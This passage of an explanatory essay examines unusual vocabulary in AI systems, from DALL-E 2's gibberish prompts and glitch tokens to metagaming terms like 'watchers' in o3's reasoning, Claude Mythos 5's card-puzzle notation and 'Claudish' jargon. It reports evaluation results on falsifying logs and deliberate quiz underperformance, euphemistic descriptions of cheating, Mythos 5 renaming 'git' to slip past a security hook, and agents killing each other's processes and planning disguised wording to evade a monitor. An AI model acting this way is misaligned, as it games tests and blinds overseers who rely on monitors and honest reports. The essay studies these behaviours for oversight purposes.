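Given a blended word, DALL-E 2 produced pictures of birds. The word had not come from one of the model's own pictures, so a string could work without that origin. Similar blends produced pictures of butterflies, rabbits and aeroplanes.

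The fragments do not have to match the encoder's tokens exactly. Millière cut the bird words at arbitrary points to make "voiscellpajaraux", which worked just as well in DALL-E 2. But in DALL-E mini, a separate system with a different design and training data, the same string produced pictures of houses. Millière suggests that DALL-E mini may have drawn French-looking architecture because the whole string looks French. Invented place names had similar effects. For example, "Woldenbüchel" produced scenes like a German or Austrian village. So the overall look of a word can matter as well as its parts, and it is hard to predict which will matter more in a given model. Millière shows sample pictures but doesn't report success rates.

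Real words with two meanings provide separate evidence that associations can mix. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) tested prompts such as "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium". In 11 of 12 pictures, DALL-E 2 drew both the animal and a baseball bat, whereas a person would settle on one meaning. An unfamiliar string with fragments from several words could plausibly mix subjects in the same way.

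Made-up words can also matter for content filters, because a filter that checks only for known words may miss them.

### How often does gibberish work?

Daras and Dimakis did not report how gibberish from other sources performed, so their paper does not show how unusual their strings were. A later experiment on a different system, described in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026), gives some idea. Fraser entered 354 strings into Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available model from 2022, and made 16 pictures for each. Each string's score is the share of its pictures whose closest match, among all 5,664 pictures, came from the same string.

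| Type of string | Example | Number | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known words, including the internet coinage "crungus" | goblin | 4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Invented from suggestive English sounds | snudgeoid | 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random but pronounceable | diwoz | 100 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Unpronounceable consonants | nkblq | 50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

If strings had no effect on the pictures, the expected score would be about 0.003, since only 15 of the other 5,663 pictures come from the same string. Even the unpronounceable strings averaged far more than that, although at least half of them scored zero. One of the fifty, "wtxmtb", scored a perfect 1. Anyone who tries enough gibberish should therefore expect to find a few strings that consistently produce similar pictures. However, the score measures visual similarity, and pictures can look alike without showing a recognisable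 subject.

Fraser attributes the suggestive strings' advantage to their sound. In English, for example, "cr-" often begins words about impact, such as "crash" and "crush". Independent research supports some influence of this kind. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, found strong evidence that CLIP and Stable Diffusion reflect a well-known human tendency to match the invented word "kiki" with spiky shapes and "bouba" with rounded ones.

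But Fraser's best examples also fit the simpler explanation. Seven suggestive strings had perfect scores, and Fraser excluded four of them for having real-world associations. For example, Fraser excluded "crashor" and "groomus" because "crash" and "groom" are English words, but counted "crashax" and "broomix" as successes, though they contain "crash" and "broom". "Crashax" produced images of dune buggies, and "broomix" produced European comic-book characters. Applying the rule consistently would leave only "snudgeoid", which produced robots. That is unsurprising, because the word ends like "android" and "humanoid".

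### Unknown words in newer image generators

An unknown word can also produce a consistent picture unrelated to it. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) studied this in the image generator Midjourney. They wrote 130 prompts likely to be unfamiliar to version 6.1, including rare names, misspellings, and Finnish and Tagalog words. Ten pictures kept returning with small variations, among them a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The Tagalog words for "child", "dog" and "fire" produced overlapping sets of these "default images".

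The comparison with unrelated words shows that the woman with a bird is a default image, though anyone who tried just one of these words could easily conclude that it meant "woman with a bird". Default images also keep their subject when the style changes. When Simonen and colleagues added phrases such as "in the style of cubism" to "kinkku", the Finnish word for ham, the same motifs came back. Passing Hilton's style test therefore wouldn't establish a supposed meaning, though failing it can count against one.

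The manual experiment makes these pictures seem more stable than they are, because every prompt started from the same random noise. With different noise, the same prompt gave different default images that shared only some motifs. Simonen and colleagues then looked for the pattern in 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made from short prompts. About 5% belonged to groups of similar pictures with dissimilar prompts. That figure depends on how they selected and grouped the pictures, so it is not an estimate for Midjourney as a whole.

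The researchers also tested how people react when the prompt they see isn't the one used to make the picture. In one case, they replaced "raven" with the made-up word "Greagoft" in a prompt for a woman with a raven on her head, but showed the 48 participants the original wording. Average satisfaction was 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for a picture made from an unaltered prompt. Participants were much less satisfied when the mismatch was obvious. People can evidently accept a picture as a match even when the model never received the key word, which is a reason for caution about the farmers and their birds.

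No one seems to have published a test of the original DALL-E 2 strings on current models. Fraser used an old model, and Simonen and colleagues stopped at Midjourney 6.1. OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 from its developer service on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, so researchers can no longer repeat the experiment there. OpenAI has since released newer image models, most recently the one described in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

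Results from 2022 may not apply to newer models. Simonen and colleagues expect default images to become rarer as models learn more words. They also note that some commercial systems rewrite prompts before generating a picture. There, a language model might correct or reinterpret an unknown string, so the image model would never receive the original.

### Deliberate new words and neglected tokens

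People can also give an image generator a new word on purpose. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called textual inversion. The user chooses a placeholder word and supplies just three to five pictures of something, such as a particular teapot. The method then finds an embedding for the word without changing the rest of the model.

The search starts from the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture". At each step, the program adds random noise to one of the pictures and has the model predict that noise, with a prompt such as "A photo of" followed by the placeholder. It then adjusts the embedding, v, to reduce the average error

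L(v) = E ‖ε − ε<sub>θ</sub>(z<sub>t</sub>, t, c<sub>v</sub>)‖².

Here ε is the noise the program added, z<sub>t</sub> is the noisy picture in compressed form, t is the noise level, and c<sub>v</sub> is the encoded prompt with v in the placeholder's position. The function ε<sub>θ</sub> is the model's prediction, and E averages over pictures, prompts and noise. After about 5,000 steps, the user can put the placeholder into ordinary sentences, for example to ask for an oil painting of the teapot.

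In the comparisons Gal and colleagues show, one learned embedding captured details that human descriptions of up to 30 words missed. Embeddings can evidently express things for which English has no convenient word. Researchers have since also used learned words to communicate with language models. The user knows which teapot the pseudo-word should produce and can see when the result is wrong, whereas "Apoploe vesrreaitais" had no such standard of correctness.

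Some tokens have the opposite problem, because they have their own embedding but it has barely been trained. This can happen in language models when developers choose the tokens using one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that was common in the first collection gets its own token, but if it hardly appears in the second, its embedding stays close to its random starting values. The model may then respond strangely, for example by failing to repeat the string when asked. The best-known of these "glitch tokens" is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

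Glitch tokens, which can look like secret words, are entries that developers put in the token set but that the model learned almost nothing about. A made-up word such as "uccoisegeljaros" has no token of its own and works instead because its fragments come from well-known words. Simonen and colleagues included glitch tokens among their Midjourney prompts as another kind of input likely to trigger default images.

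### Response without use

In terms of Lewis's signalling game, the prompt experiments tested DALL-E 2 only as a receiver. At least one string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", worked like a word in the limited sense that it produced pictures of birds fairly regularly, so a user could learn it and use it to get them.

There is much less evidence that DALL-E 2 acted as a sender. To do so, it would have had to write "Apoploe vesrreaitais" more often in pictures about birds than in others. The string came from a picture about vegetables, and Daras and Dimakis had to imagine a conversation that connected vegetables with birds. The whale example fits better, but it is only one case. Bach's report that the words changed every time also counts against a stable code. A proper test would have collected the text from many pictures on known subjects, used every string as a prompt, and asked people to guess the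 original subject from the new pictures alone.

Even a positive result would have shown only that the text was associated with the subject. DALL-E 2 made each picture separately, and text in one picture became input for another only if a person typed it in. The strings therefore played no part in communication between models or in any reasoning by DALL-E 2, and "hidden vocabulary" is a misleading name for a few accidental associations. In a language model's chain of thought, by contrast, an odd word becomes input for later steps and can affect what the model does next.

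## What do the odd words in OpenAI's reasoning traces mean?

OpenAI's reasoning models have produced some of the strangest published chains of thought. A few of the odd words, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", refer to something a reader can identify. Others, such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade", often appear in repetitive runs with no clear reference. The best evidence on "watchers" and similar words comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study of o3 that OpenAI published in March 2026. In it, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya mainly studied a habit of reasoning and came across the vocabulary in the process.

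### Reasoning about the test instead of the task

In tabletop games, players "metagame" when they use knowledge from outside the game to decide what to do in it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya apply the word to reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. In one of their tests, the instructions tell the model not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considers breaking the rule, reasons that "they will see I executed code", and decides to comply. This reasoning would not count as metagaming if everything the model knew about the monitoring had come from the prompt.

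Metagaming is broader than suspecting a test. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, and it can be wrong about what earns reward. One trace refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while discussing the same scoring system. Another uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that by the end of the training they studied, it was difficult to answer even simple questions, such as whether the model believed it was in an alignment test.

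The study covers a part of o3's reinforcement learning that trained only capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers ran the same tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points. In alignment tests, the share of traces that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. On hard engineering tasks, that share stayed at zero, but the broader measure of metagaming rose there too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming became more common while the traces stayed about the same length.

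Incentives affected whether talk of evaluation increased over training. In a quiz, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Talk of evaluation increased significantly. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment, they found no such increase.

### Counting what a word refers to

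Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted words in reasoning traces from five alignment tests. The tests give the model a chance to falsify a survey, underperform on a quiz, alter logs, pretend to have finished an impossible coding job, or deceive another player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The traces contained unexpected terms for oversight, and a term's meaning could change during training. The researchers tracked "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator".

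For each checkpoint, they sorted the uses of a word by whether it referred to something inside or outside the scenario. In a game, for example, "scoreboard" would refer to something inside the scenario if it meant the display of the players' points, and to something outside if it meant whatever would score the model's own behaviour after the run.

This method separates a rise in how often a word appears from a rise in the share of its uses that point outside the scenario, which a simple word count would mix up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early checkpoint uses "scoreboard" 20 times, 5 of them pointing outside the scenario, and a late one uses it 200 times, 150 of them pointing outside. The word has become ten times as frequent, and the share of outside uses has risen from 25% to 75%. The first change alone could just reflect a growing habit of using the word. Schoen and Nitishinskaya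 found that the four words were rare early in training and later became more frequent, with a larger share of their uses pointing outside the scenario.

This is good evidence that the words came to refer to oversight, but weaker evidence that their meanings changed. A model that reasons more about graders will mention them more, using whatever words are available. "Reward" already has a technical sense in machine learning, and "watchers" is a slightly odd but reasonable name for people or programs that watch. "Aggregator" is a better candidate for semantic drift, because it ordinarily means something that collects material from several sources, and few readers would take it to mean an overseer. A stronger test would hold the topic fixed by giving early and late checkpoints the same sentence and comparing how they continue it.

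The counts also don't show how often "watchers" appears in everyday work, because all five tests were designed to reveal misbehaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they first chose the five tests for technical reasons and had no principled reason to combine them.

Still, the counts would help someone reading a trace. In a story about a guarded warehouse, "watchers might check" would probably refer to the guards. In a trace from late in o3's training, the model may also be reasoning about who checks its own output. The reader can often tell which is meant from the surrounding sentences, particularly if the scenario contains nobody who could be watching.

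These words were hard to find. The researchers could detect some unusual vocabulary by comparing how often each word occurs in reasoning traces and in general web text, then looking at the extreme outliers. That works for a word like "disclaim", but "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were much less conspicuous, and spotting them took extensive manual reading.

### "Redwood" as a general label

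When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it reported that the model sometimes recognised an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for "nearly anything AI Safety or evaluation related".

Their own counts support this. Across the five tests, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI". Most uses related to deception, evaluation or alignment, though some are hard to connect with the real organisation. The word also appeared alongside "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", mostly where the model recalled "similar tasks" that it may have made up.

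If this is right, "Redwood" has become a general label, much as British speakers use "hoover", a company's name, for any vacuum cleaner. One published trace reads: "This dataset might come from Redwood RL research about 'exploiting oversight'". ("RL" is reinforcement learning.) Taken literally, this is a guess about who made the dataset. If "Redwood" is a general label, the sentence means something like "this looks like a safety test about getting around oversight". The word "research" slightly favours the literal reading, but one sentence isn't enough to decide between the two.

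On both readings the model is treating the task as a test of its honesty, so for many purposes the difference is unimportant, though it matters to an evaluator who wants to know who the model believes it is dealing with. A reader could look for traces that contrast Redwood with another evaluator or mention facts specific to the organisation, which would be evidence that the word is a proper name. More cases like the mine-safety one would weaken that reading.

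METR got useful information from GPT-5's reasoning traces despite their odd vocabulary. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review in which an AI system read the traces and detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. However, the detected cases don't show how many others the review missed.

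### Repeated words with no clear reference

The other group of words is much harder to interpret. While working on a chemistry question about a ring-shaped molecule, o3 wrote: "But vantage illusions parted. Ok overshadow. Let's compute. But illusions parted." "Let's compute" is clear, and "But" and "Ok" appear where a person might use them when hitting a problem and starting again. The remaining words have no obvious connection with the molecule.

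Guessing a meaning and checking it against other uses works for "autop-run", but it fails for phrases such as "illusions parted" and "vantage". "Illusions parted" might mean that an approach has failed, which would fit "But illusions parted". But the same trace also contains "Let's replicate vantage illusions parted", where the model would be proposing to replicate a failure. "Vantage" is something to create in one line and an action in another, where the model writes "Let's vantage". "Let's marinade" could just about mean "let's think it over", and it is the only one of these phrases with an easy paraphrase. With enough ingenuity, a reader can find some meaning for each line, but that meaning doesn't help predict how the phrase will be used in the next.

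Asking the model doesn't help much. One user gave o3 a string of these words, beginning "marinade parted illusions overshadow", and told it to think about them until it had worked them out. It treated the lengths of the words as a code, then tried their first letters, synonyms and a simple substitution cipher. It also considered that the string might be nonsense. Then it repeated the string more than a dozen times in a row, wrote "(lol)", and went back to looking for a cipher. It never connected the puzzle with its own habit of writing these words.

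This is one anecdote, and a habit can affect a model's reasoning even if the model can't explain it. The repeated words could help o3 solve problems without referring to anything, and an isolated "overshadow" could work differently from a loop of fourteen identical lines.

OpenAI's researchers associate "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" with "degenerate reasoning", meaning stretches where the text has broken down. These stretches were much rarer before o3's safety training. They don't seem to be unique to o3, since METR found fragments such as "Ear illusions" in GPT-5's reasoning.

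### The same word can do both

The odd words in the traces can't be sorted into those that refer to something and those that don't. "Parted" and "vantage" both occur in the chemistry gibberish, but o3 also used them in the trace about the ban on code, where it wrote that using code "is parted of conversation" and that "They can inspect vantage of conversation". There, "parted" looks like a slip for "part", and "vantage" seems to mean something like a view or record of the conversation. A reader can easily follow the argument that the model's use of code would be visible to whoever is monitoring it.

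"Disclaim" and "illusions" can be meaningful as well. In another trace, o3 had to say whether a question was part of its developers' oversight of its behaviour. It reasoned that ChatGPT "is designed to disclaim illusions of oversight", so the expected answer was no. The phrase is awkward, but "disclaim" has roughly its dictionary sense and the reasoning is clear. OpenAI notes that the model's answer was wrong.

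"Myself" is another intermediate case. The trace about the ban on code contains "Myself (analysis channel) is internal", where the analysis channel is the part of the output that holds the chain of thought. "Myself" may therefore be a name for the model as the writer of its hidden reasoning, distinct from the ChatGPT that users talk to. But the same trace later has "Myself as ChatGPT", and in a different test the model wrote "Myself want to pass". "I" would work just as well in both. "Myself" also appears in the repetitive runs. The narrower sense may exist, but these examples don't establish it.

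A fixed glossary would therefore give readers false confidence. They have to judge each use separately, and the most helpful evidence is usually whether the surrounding words still form an argument.

### Other scripts in GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, showed a different oddity. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that a near-final version often used non-English words in its reasoning. OpenAI reported the finding in the model's system card, which describes its safety tests.

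| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The share for GPT-5.3-Codex is about 34 times the share for GPT-5. It is still small, but reasoning traces can run to many thousands of tokens, so a reader would see these words regularly.

Apollo found that the foreign words were often coherent substitutions for English words with a suitable meaning. A person who knows the language, or a translation program, can read such a sentence. These substitutions are therefore very different from "vantage illusions parted", even though a page with several scripts may look more alarming. Apollo also found that foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. The overall percentage of foreign words therefore combines occasional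 switches of language with a symptom of breakdown, and doesn't show how much each contributed.

Script is also an imperfect measure of language because it misses Spanish or German words, which use the Latin alphabet. The figures are shares of tokens, not words, and a single word can take several tokens, especially in a script that is less common in the text developers used to build the token set. Comparing the models is more informative than the percentages, provided that Apollo gave them similar tasks.

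### Does the pattern persist in later models?

Metagaming continued after o3's safety training, though unevenly. The table uses figures from OpenAI's study to compare o3 at the end of capability training with the released model.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
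| Underperforming in a quiz | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large drop in the log test may mean that the model learned to behave well for better reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on how to tell these apart. The same doubt would apply to a fall in the use of "watchers". Metagaming was rare in real use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

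OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most detailed published evidence on a later model. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra did so in 50.6% of samples at its maximum setting. In OpenAI's own measurements, Astra sometimes showed more metagaming than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes less. Metagaming increased slightly during Astra's training, by an amount that varied between datasets.

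In OpenAI's evaluations, another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the traces and flagged metagaming. The measurement depends on the monitor recognising how Astra refers to oversight. If Astra had its own equivalent of "aggregator" and the monitor took it literally, the true rate of metagaming would be higher than the reported one.

The few traces OpenAI has published from these newer models are terse but mostly readable. GPT-5.5 begins one with "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction", which is ordinary English with some small words missing. That trace contains none of o3's repeated words. These examples come from a test of whether models can follow unusual instructions about their reasoning style, so they may not be typical.

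OpenAI did find a different problem with Astra's wording. In coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, Astra often presented its workaround as normal code modularisation (dividing a program into separate parts), while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described the same sort of workaround as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "mildly euphemistic" and doesn't regard it as necessarily deliberate. "Modularisation" is a standard programming term, so a search for rare words or foreign scripts wouldn't find it. Most of the overall decline in Astra's monitorability occurred because its traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty.

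OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews safety findings that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Neither finding is about vocabulary, and no one seems to have published counts of "watchers" or "Redwood" for either model, or a share of non-Latin script to compare with GPT-5.3-Codex's. Reasoning about oversight has clearly persisted in OpenAI's models, but it is unknown whether they still use o3's words for it.

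## How readable is the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude models?

Anthropic has found that some reasoning traces from one of its Claude models turn into a dense notation of card symbols, arrows and emojis. Claude also reports its work to users in "Claudish", a clipped, technical prose that many users find hard to follow. People who approve an agent's work usually see only the report, which can be fairly readable even when the reasoning is not.

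### The training review of Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes their reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. Most of the difficulty came from jargon and telegraphic writing, which leaves out small words. Almost completely illegible passages were rare.

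The worst examples came from a review of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Training produces far more transcripts than people can read, so Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand from across much of the process. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, summarised the transcripts in parts, then summarised those summaries, and rated every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

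The most notable finding was that the model's reasoning became illegible in a few training environments, which are types of task with their own rules and scoring. During long runs in these environments, the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. It typically returned to more normal language shortly before it called a tool or replied to a person.

This return to normal writing suggests that the model hadn't lost its command of English. It may have worked like a person who makes private notes and then writes a clear letter. But the switch also means that readers can't tell from a tidy reply what the reasoning looked like.

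Anthropic saw few hints of deception or very surprising behaviour in the transcripts, and no clear sign that the model was pursuing a consistent aim of its own. This is less reassuring about the illegible passages than about the transcripts as a whole, because a summarising model can miss what it can't follow. Anthropic's review includes no figure for how well Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 understood those passages. The model's actions and final answers are a partial check, because it usually wrote them more normally.

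### Reading the card-puzzle notes

Illegible reasoning was most frequent and most extreme in a card puzzle. Near the end of training, Mythos 5 would start the puzzle in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning, the language gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic published an extreme passage from one of these episodes. This is the passage that Belshaw suspected was more compression than language.

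Anthropic doesn't name the game, but the notes fit a version of the solitaire game FreeCell. In FreeCell, the player builds columns of cards in descending order and alternating colours, and can set single cards aside in a few spaces called cells. Every move in the passage that names both cards follows the building rule. For example, "J♥→Q♠" puts a red jack on a black queen, and "7♣→8♥" puts a black seven on a red eight. So the arrow marks a move, and "t2" is the second column. The column numbers go no higher than 8, and FreeCell has eight columns.

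With the rules in hand, a reader can work out much of the jargon:

- "Celled" describes a card that is in a cell.
- To "dig" a column is to remove cards from it to reach the ones below or to empty it.
- A card "drains" when it leaves its cell for a column.
- A "seat" is a place on a column where a card can legally go.
- A card's "window" is the period it spends in a cell.
- The "rotator" seems to be the one remaining cell, which several cards have to use in turn.

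One stretch of the passage then becomes quite clear:

| Mythos 5's notes | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| {6♠}+2 | The six of spades is in a cell, and two cells are free. |
| +9♥-(t1-dig):-{6♠ 9♥}+1 | Digging column 1 puts the nine of hearts in a cell, which leaves one free. |
| +4♣-(t2-dig):-{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL | Digging column 2 puts the four of clubs in the last free cell. |
| 9♦8♠→10♣-✓-no-cell | In column 6, the nine of diamonds and eight of spades can move onto the ten of clubs without using a cell. |
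| 8♥→CELL-✗-FULL | The eight of hearts needs a cell, but there are none left. |

Each line adds up to three cells, one fewer than in standard FreeCell. Two skull emojis follow the last line, and skulls elsewhere in the passage also tend to mark failed plans. The model then considers digging column 6 before column 2.

The rules of FreeCell also let a reader test a guess about what a word means. "Chunk" seems to mean a run of cards that moves together, and "chunk-cap" the longest run the player can move. The player moves a run by parking its cards one at a time in empty cells, so if no column is empty, the longest possible run is the number of empty cells plus one. When all the cells are full, the longest run should be 1, and the notes give a "chunk-cap" of 1 at that point.

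The term "cap-4" also appears next to a plan to move the chunk onto the king of clubs, after which the eight of hearts is supposed to go on the nine of spades. A run that fits under the king and ends with that nine would have four cards (queen, jack, ten and nine). This reading may be wrong in detail, but a wrong guess would be unlikely to fit so many of the numbers.

Some of the passage remains unreadable. The labels "(ii)" and "(iv)" seem to refer to an earlier list, and "crack" might be the moment when a column opens up, but nothing in the passage confirms it. "F-F-F-F-F" could be short for "full" or an expression of frustration, like the German "verdammt" ("damn") near the end. The model also revises its plans mid-line without marking the change, so the argument is hard to follow even for someone who knows every term. Without the layout of the cards, a reader can't tell whether any of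 the plans would work.

The passage is therefore much closer to a chess player's shorthand than to o3's "vantage illusions parted". It contains an argument about which cards need which cells, and when. Anthropic can still fairly call it illegible, because few readers would recover that argument at normal reading speed.

The puzzle is also an unusually easy case, because its rules are public and it has only 52 cards, all with standard names. In a large software project, a newly coined term might refer to something the reader has never seen, with no simple rule for testing a guess. Reading the trace from the beginning would help, because the notation develops gradually from ordinary language.

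### New names that get around a check

While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found two cases in which Mythos 5 changed its wording to get around a real or perceived restriction. In the first, a security hook (a program that inspects commands before they run) was meant to block commands such as "git", a standard tool for tracking versions of code. Mythos 5 defined "G" as another name for "git" and used that instead. A programmer would understand this at once, but the hook didn't catch it.

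The other case involved several Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems. A faulty setup sometimes started them in the same working directory, with shared files and limits. The agents killed each other's processes and tried to protect their own. They sometimes decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary" because they wrongly assumed that a guardrail was killing processes based on keywords in their thinking.

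Anthropic observed this only once, but it is more troubling than the card puzzle because the mathematics agents intended to change their words to avoid a monitor. The puzzle notes look like a by-product of long and difficult work, and nothing in the published passage concerns a monitor. The mathematics agents still described their plan plainly enough for the automated monitoring to flag it. Mythos 5 was also generally worse than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a reasoning monitor in tests of this ability.

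### Did later models become easier to read?

Some of the next models were more readable and others less. The forum post *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* appears to quote Anthropic's findings on Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model from the same summer. Measures of illegible thinking were "up somewhat from earlier models", mostly because of dense or repetitive text and occasional words in the wrong language.

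Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of about 1.5 million training episodes from thousands of environments. Opus 4.8 summarised the episodes, various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the models' noteworthy claims. The review did not find the drift into dense notation seen in Mythos 5. The closest cases were single words or fragments in a foreign script in otherwise coherent reasoning.

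But in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a judge model flagged more "illegible thinking" in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8. Anthropic defines this as "un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow". The judge scores about 3,200 sessions per model, in which an investigator model probes the tested model in simulated scenarios.

These findings are compatible because the training review covered recurring or notable behaviour and would probably have caught pages of skulls and arrows, while the audit can also detect a modest increase in ordinary density. The training reviews of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 aren't directly comparable, because the Opus 5 review covered only the final phase of training and the two models may have had different tasks. The absence of the notation is good news about Opus 5, but it doesn't show that Anthropic found and fixed the cause.

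The same audit found less "unfaithful thinking" in Opus 5, meaning reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the model's output. Opus 5's reasoning thus appears to have become harder to read but more consistent with what users saw. However, these scores aren't fully independent, since a judge may miss a discrepancy in text it can't follow.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported slightly more illegible thinking than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. Together, the audits suggest that Opus 4.8 was the easiest of these models to read, followed by Opus 5, then Mythos 5.1, with Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 last. Readability rose in some releases and fell in others, so this ranking is no guide to Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later in the autumn.

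The audit scores warrant caution for two reasons. Mythos 5 was the judge in the Opus 5 audit, and a Claude model may find Claude's jargon easier to follow than a person would. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audit covers very long tasks and several agents working together relatively thinly. Mythos 5's notation appeared in long runs, so the audit may miss some of the conditions in which reasoning is hardest to read.

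Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) says that the model, like Opus 5.5, "writes more clearly than our previous generation of models", but gives no measurement. The claim is about the text that users see, and a model that writes clearly for users may still reason in shorthand.

### Claudish

Users complain about a style of writing called Claudish. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for Claudish, describes it as compact technical vocabulary packed into very short statements about fairly complicated relationships. His examples include "gated on" and "load-bearing". mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, a guide for users, lists other terms that Claude leaves undefined in specifications and plans.

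| Expression | Where it comes from | Plain version in a report |
|---|---|---|
| gated on review | Software and hardware, where a gate controls what can pass | can't go ahead until someone reviews it |
| load-bearing | Building, where a load-bearing wall holds up part of the structure | other things depend on it |
| byte-identical | Computing | exactly the same, down to the last character |
| blast radius | Explosives, and later software engineering | everything a failure would affect |
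| fan out | Electronics and computing | divide the work among several processes or agents |
| clique | Mathematics, where every member of a clique is connected to every other | a group of closely connected parts |

As Deng points out, most of these terms already existed in technical fields. Google's style guide for technical writers treats "blast radius" as jargon and suggests "affected area" instead. "Seam", another term the models use often, appeared in Michael Feathers's 2004 book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, where it means a place where a developer can change a program's behaviour without editing the code there.

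Deng says the novelty lies in how often Claude uses the terms, how it combines them and how much it compresses the result. He also thinks Claude can draw on precise terms from more communities than any one person would know. This explains why even an expert can find a report hard to read. A search for invented words would miss these terms because they already exist. For example, a software engineer may know "byte-identical" but not "clique", while a mathematician may know only "clique".

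A term's technical origin doesn't guarantee that Claude uses it precisely. "Load-bearing" is clear when it describes a wall, but when it describes a line of code, an assumption or a sentence in an essay, it may mean that something would fail without it or only that it is important. Some users find Claude's use of the word ambiguous for this reason. If its meaning has become looser, that is a mild case of semantic drift, but most of Claude's distinctive vocabulary is still English jargon.

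Deng's translator uses ProgramAsWeights, a research project from his group that turns a plain-language description of a task into a small neural network that runs locally. The translator comes with a dictionary of expressions he has noticed. He built it partly to make the phenomenon easier to see, and it received more than a million views on X.

People also use the nickname for habits that have little to do with compression. *El claudés no es un meme* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a Spanish blog post, gives the example "orchestrate a comprehensive refactor across the codebase lifecycle", which is long-winded and sounds like corporate English. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) traces another tic to July 2025, when the programming tool Claude Code asked whether it should delete some code. The user answered "Yes please", and Claude replied "You're absolutely right!" Since "Yes please" can't be right or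 wrong, the reply was little more than a reflex. Such phrases may be tiresome, but they rarely make it harder to understand what happened to the code.

According to Jadhav, such tics don't last long. Users notice a phrase, someone files a bug report, a website starts to track it, and then the phrase disappears in the next model. Jadhav attributes the phrases to training and thinks only a new model can change them, though users can also ask for plainer language. The playful verbs that Claude Code displays while it works are different, because a person wrote them and users can change them in the settings. If the tics change with every release, a dictionary of Claudish will need regular updates.

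Some users report that Claude uses more jargon the longer it works without human input, and when several Claude agents work together. This is plausible, since a term could spread between agents as names did in the naming game, and other Claude agents are unlikely to ask what "load-bearing" means. But these reports are impressions, and long jobs and teams of agents also tend to involve harder technical problems, which would produce more jargon anyway. Counting the same terms in similar tasks, with one agent and with several, would help separate the two explanations.

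### Are people adopting it?

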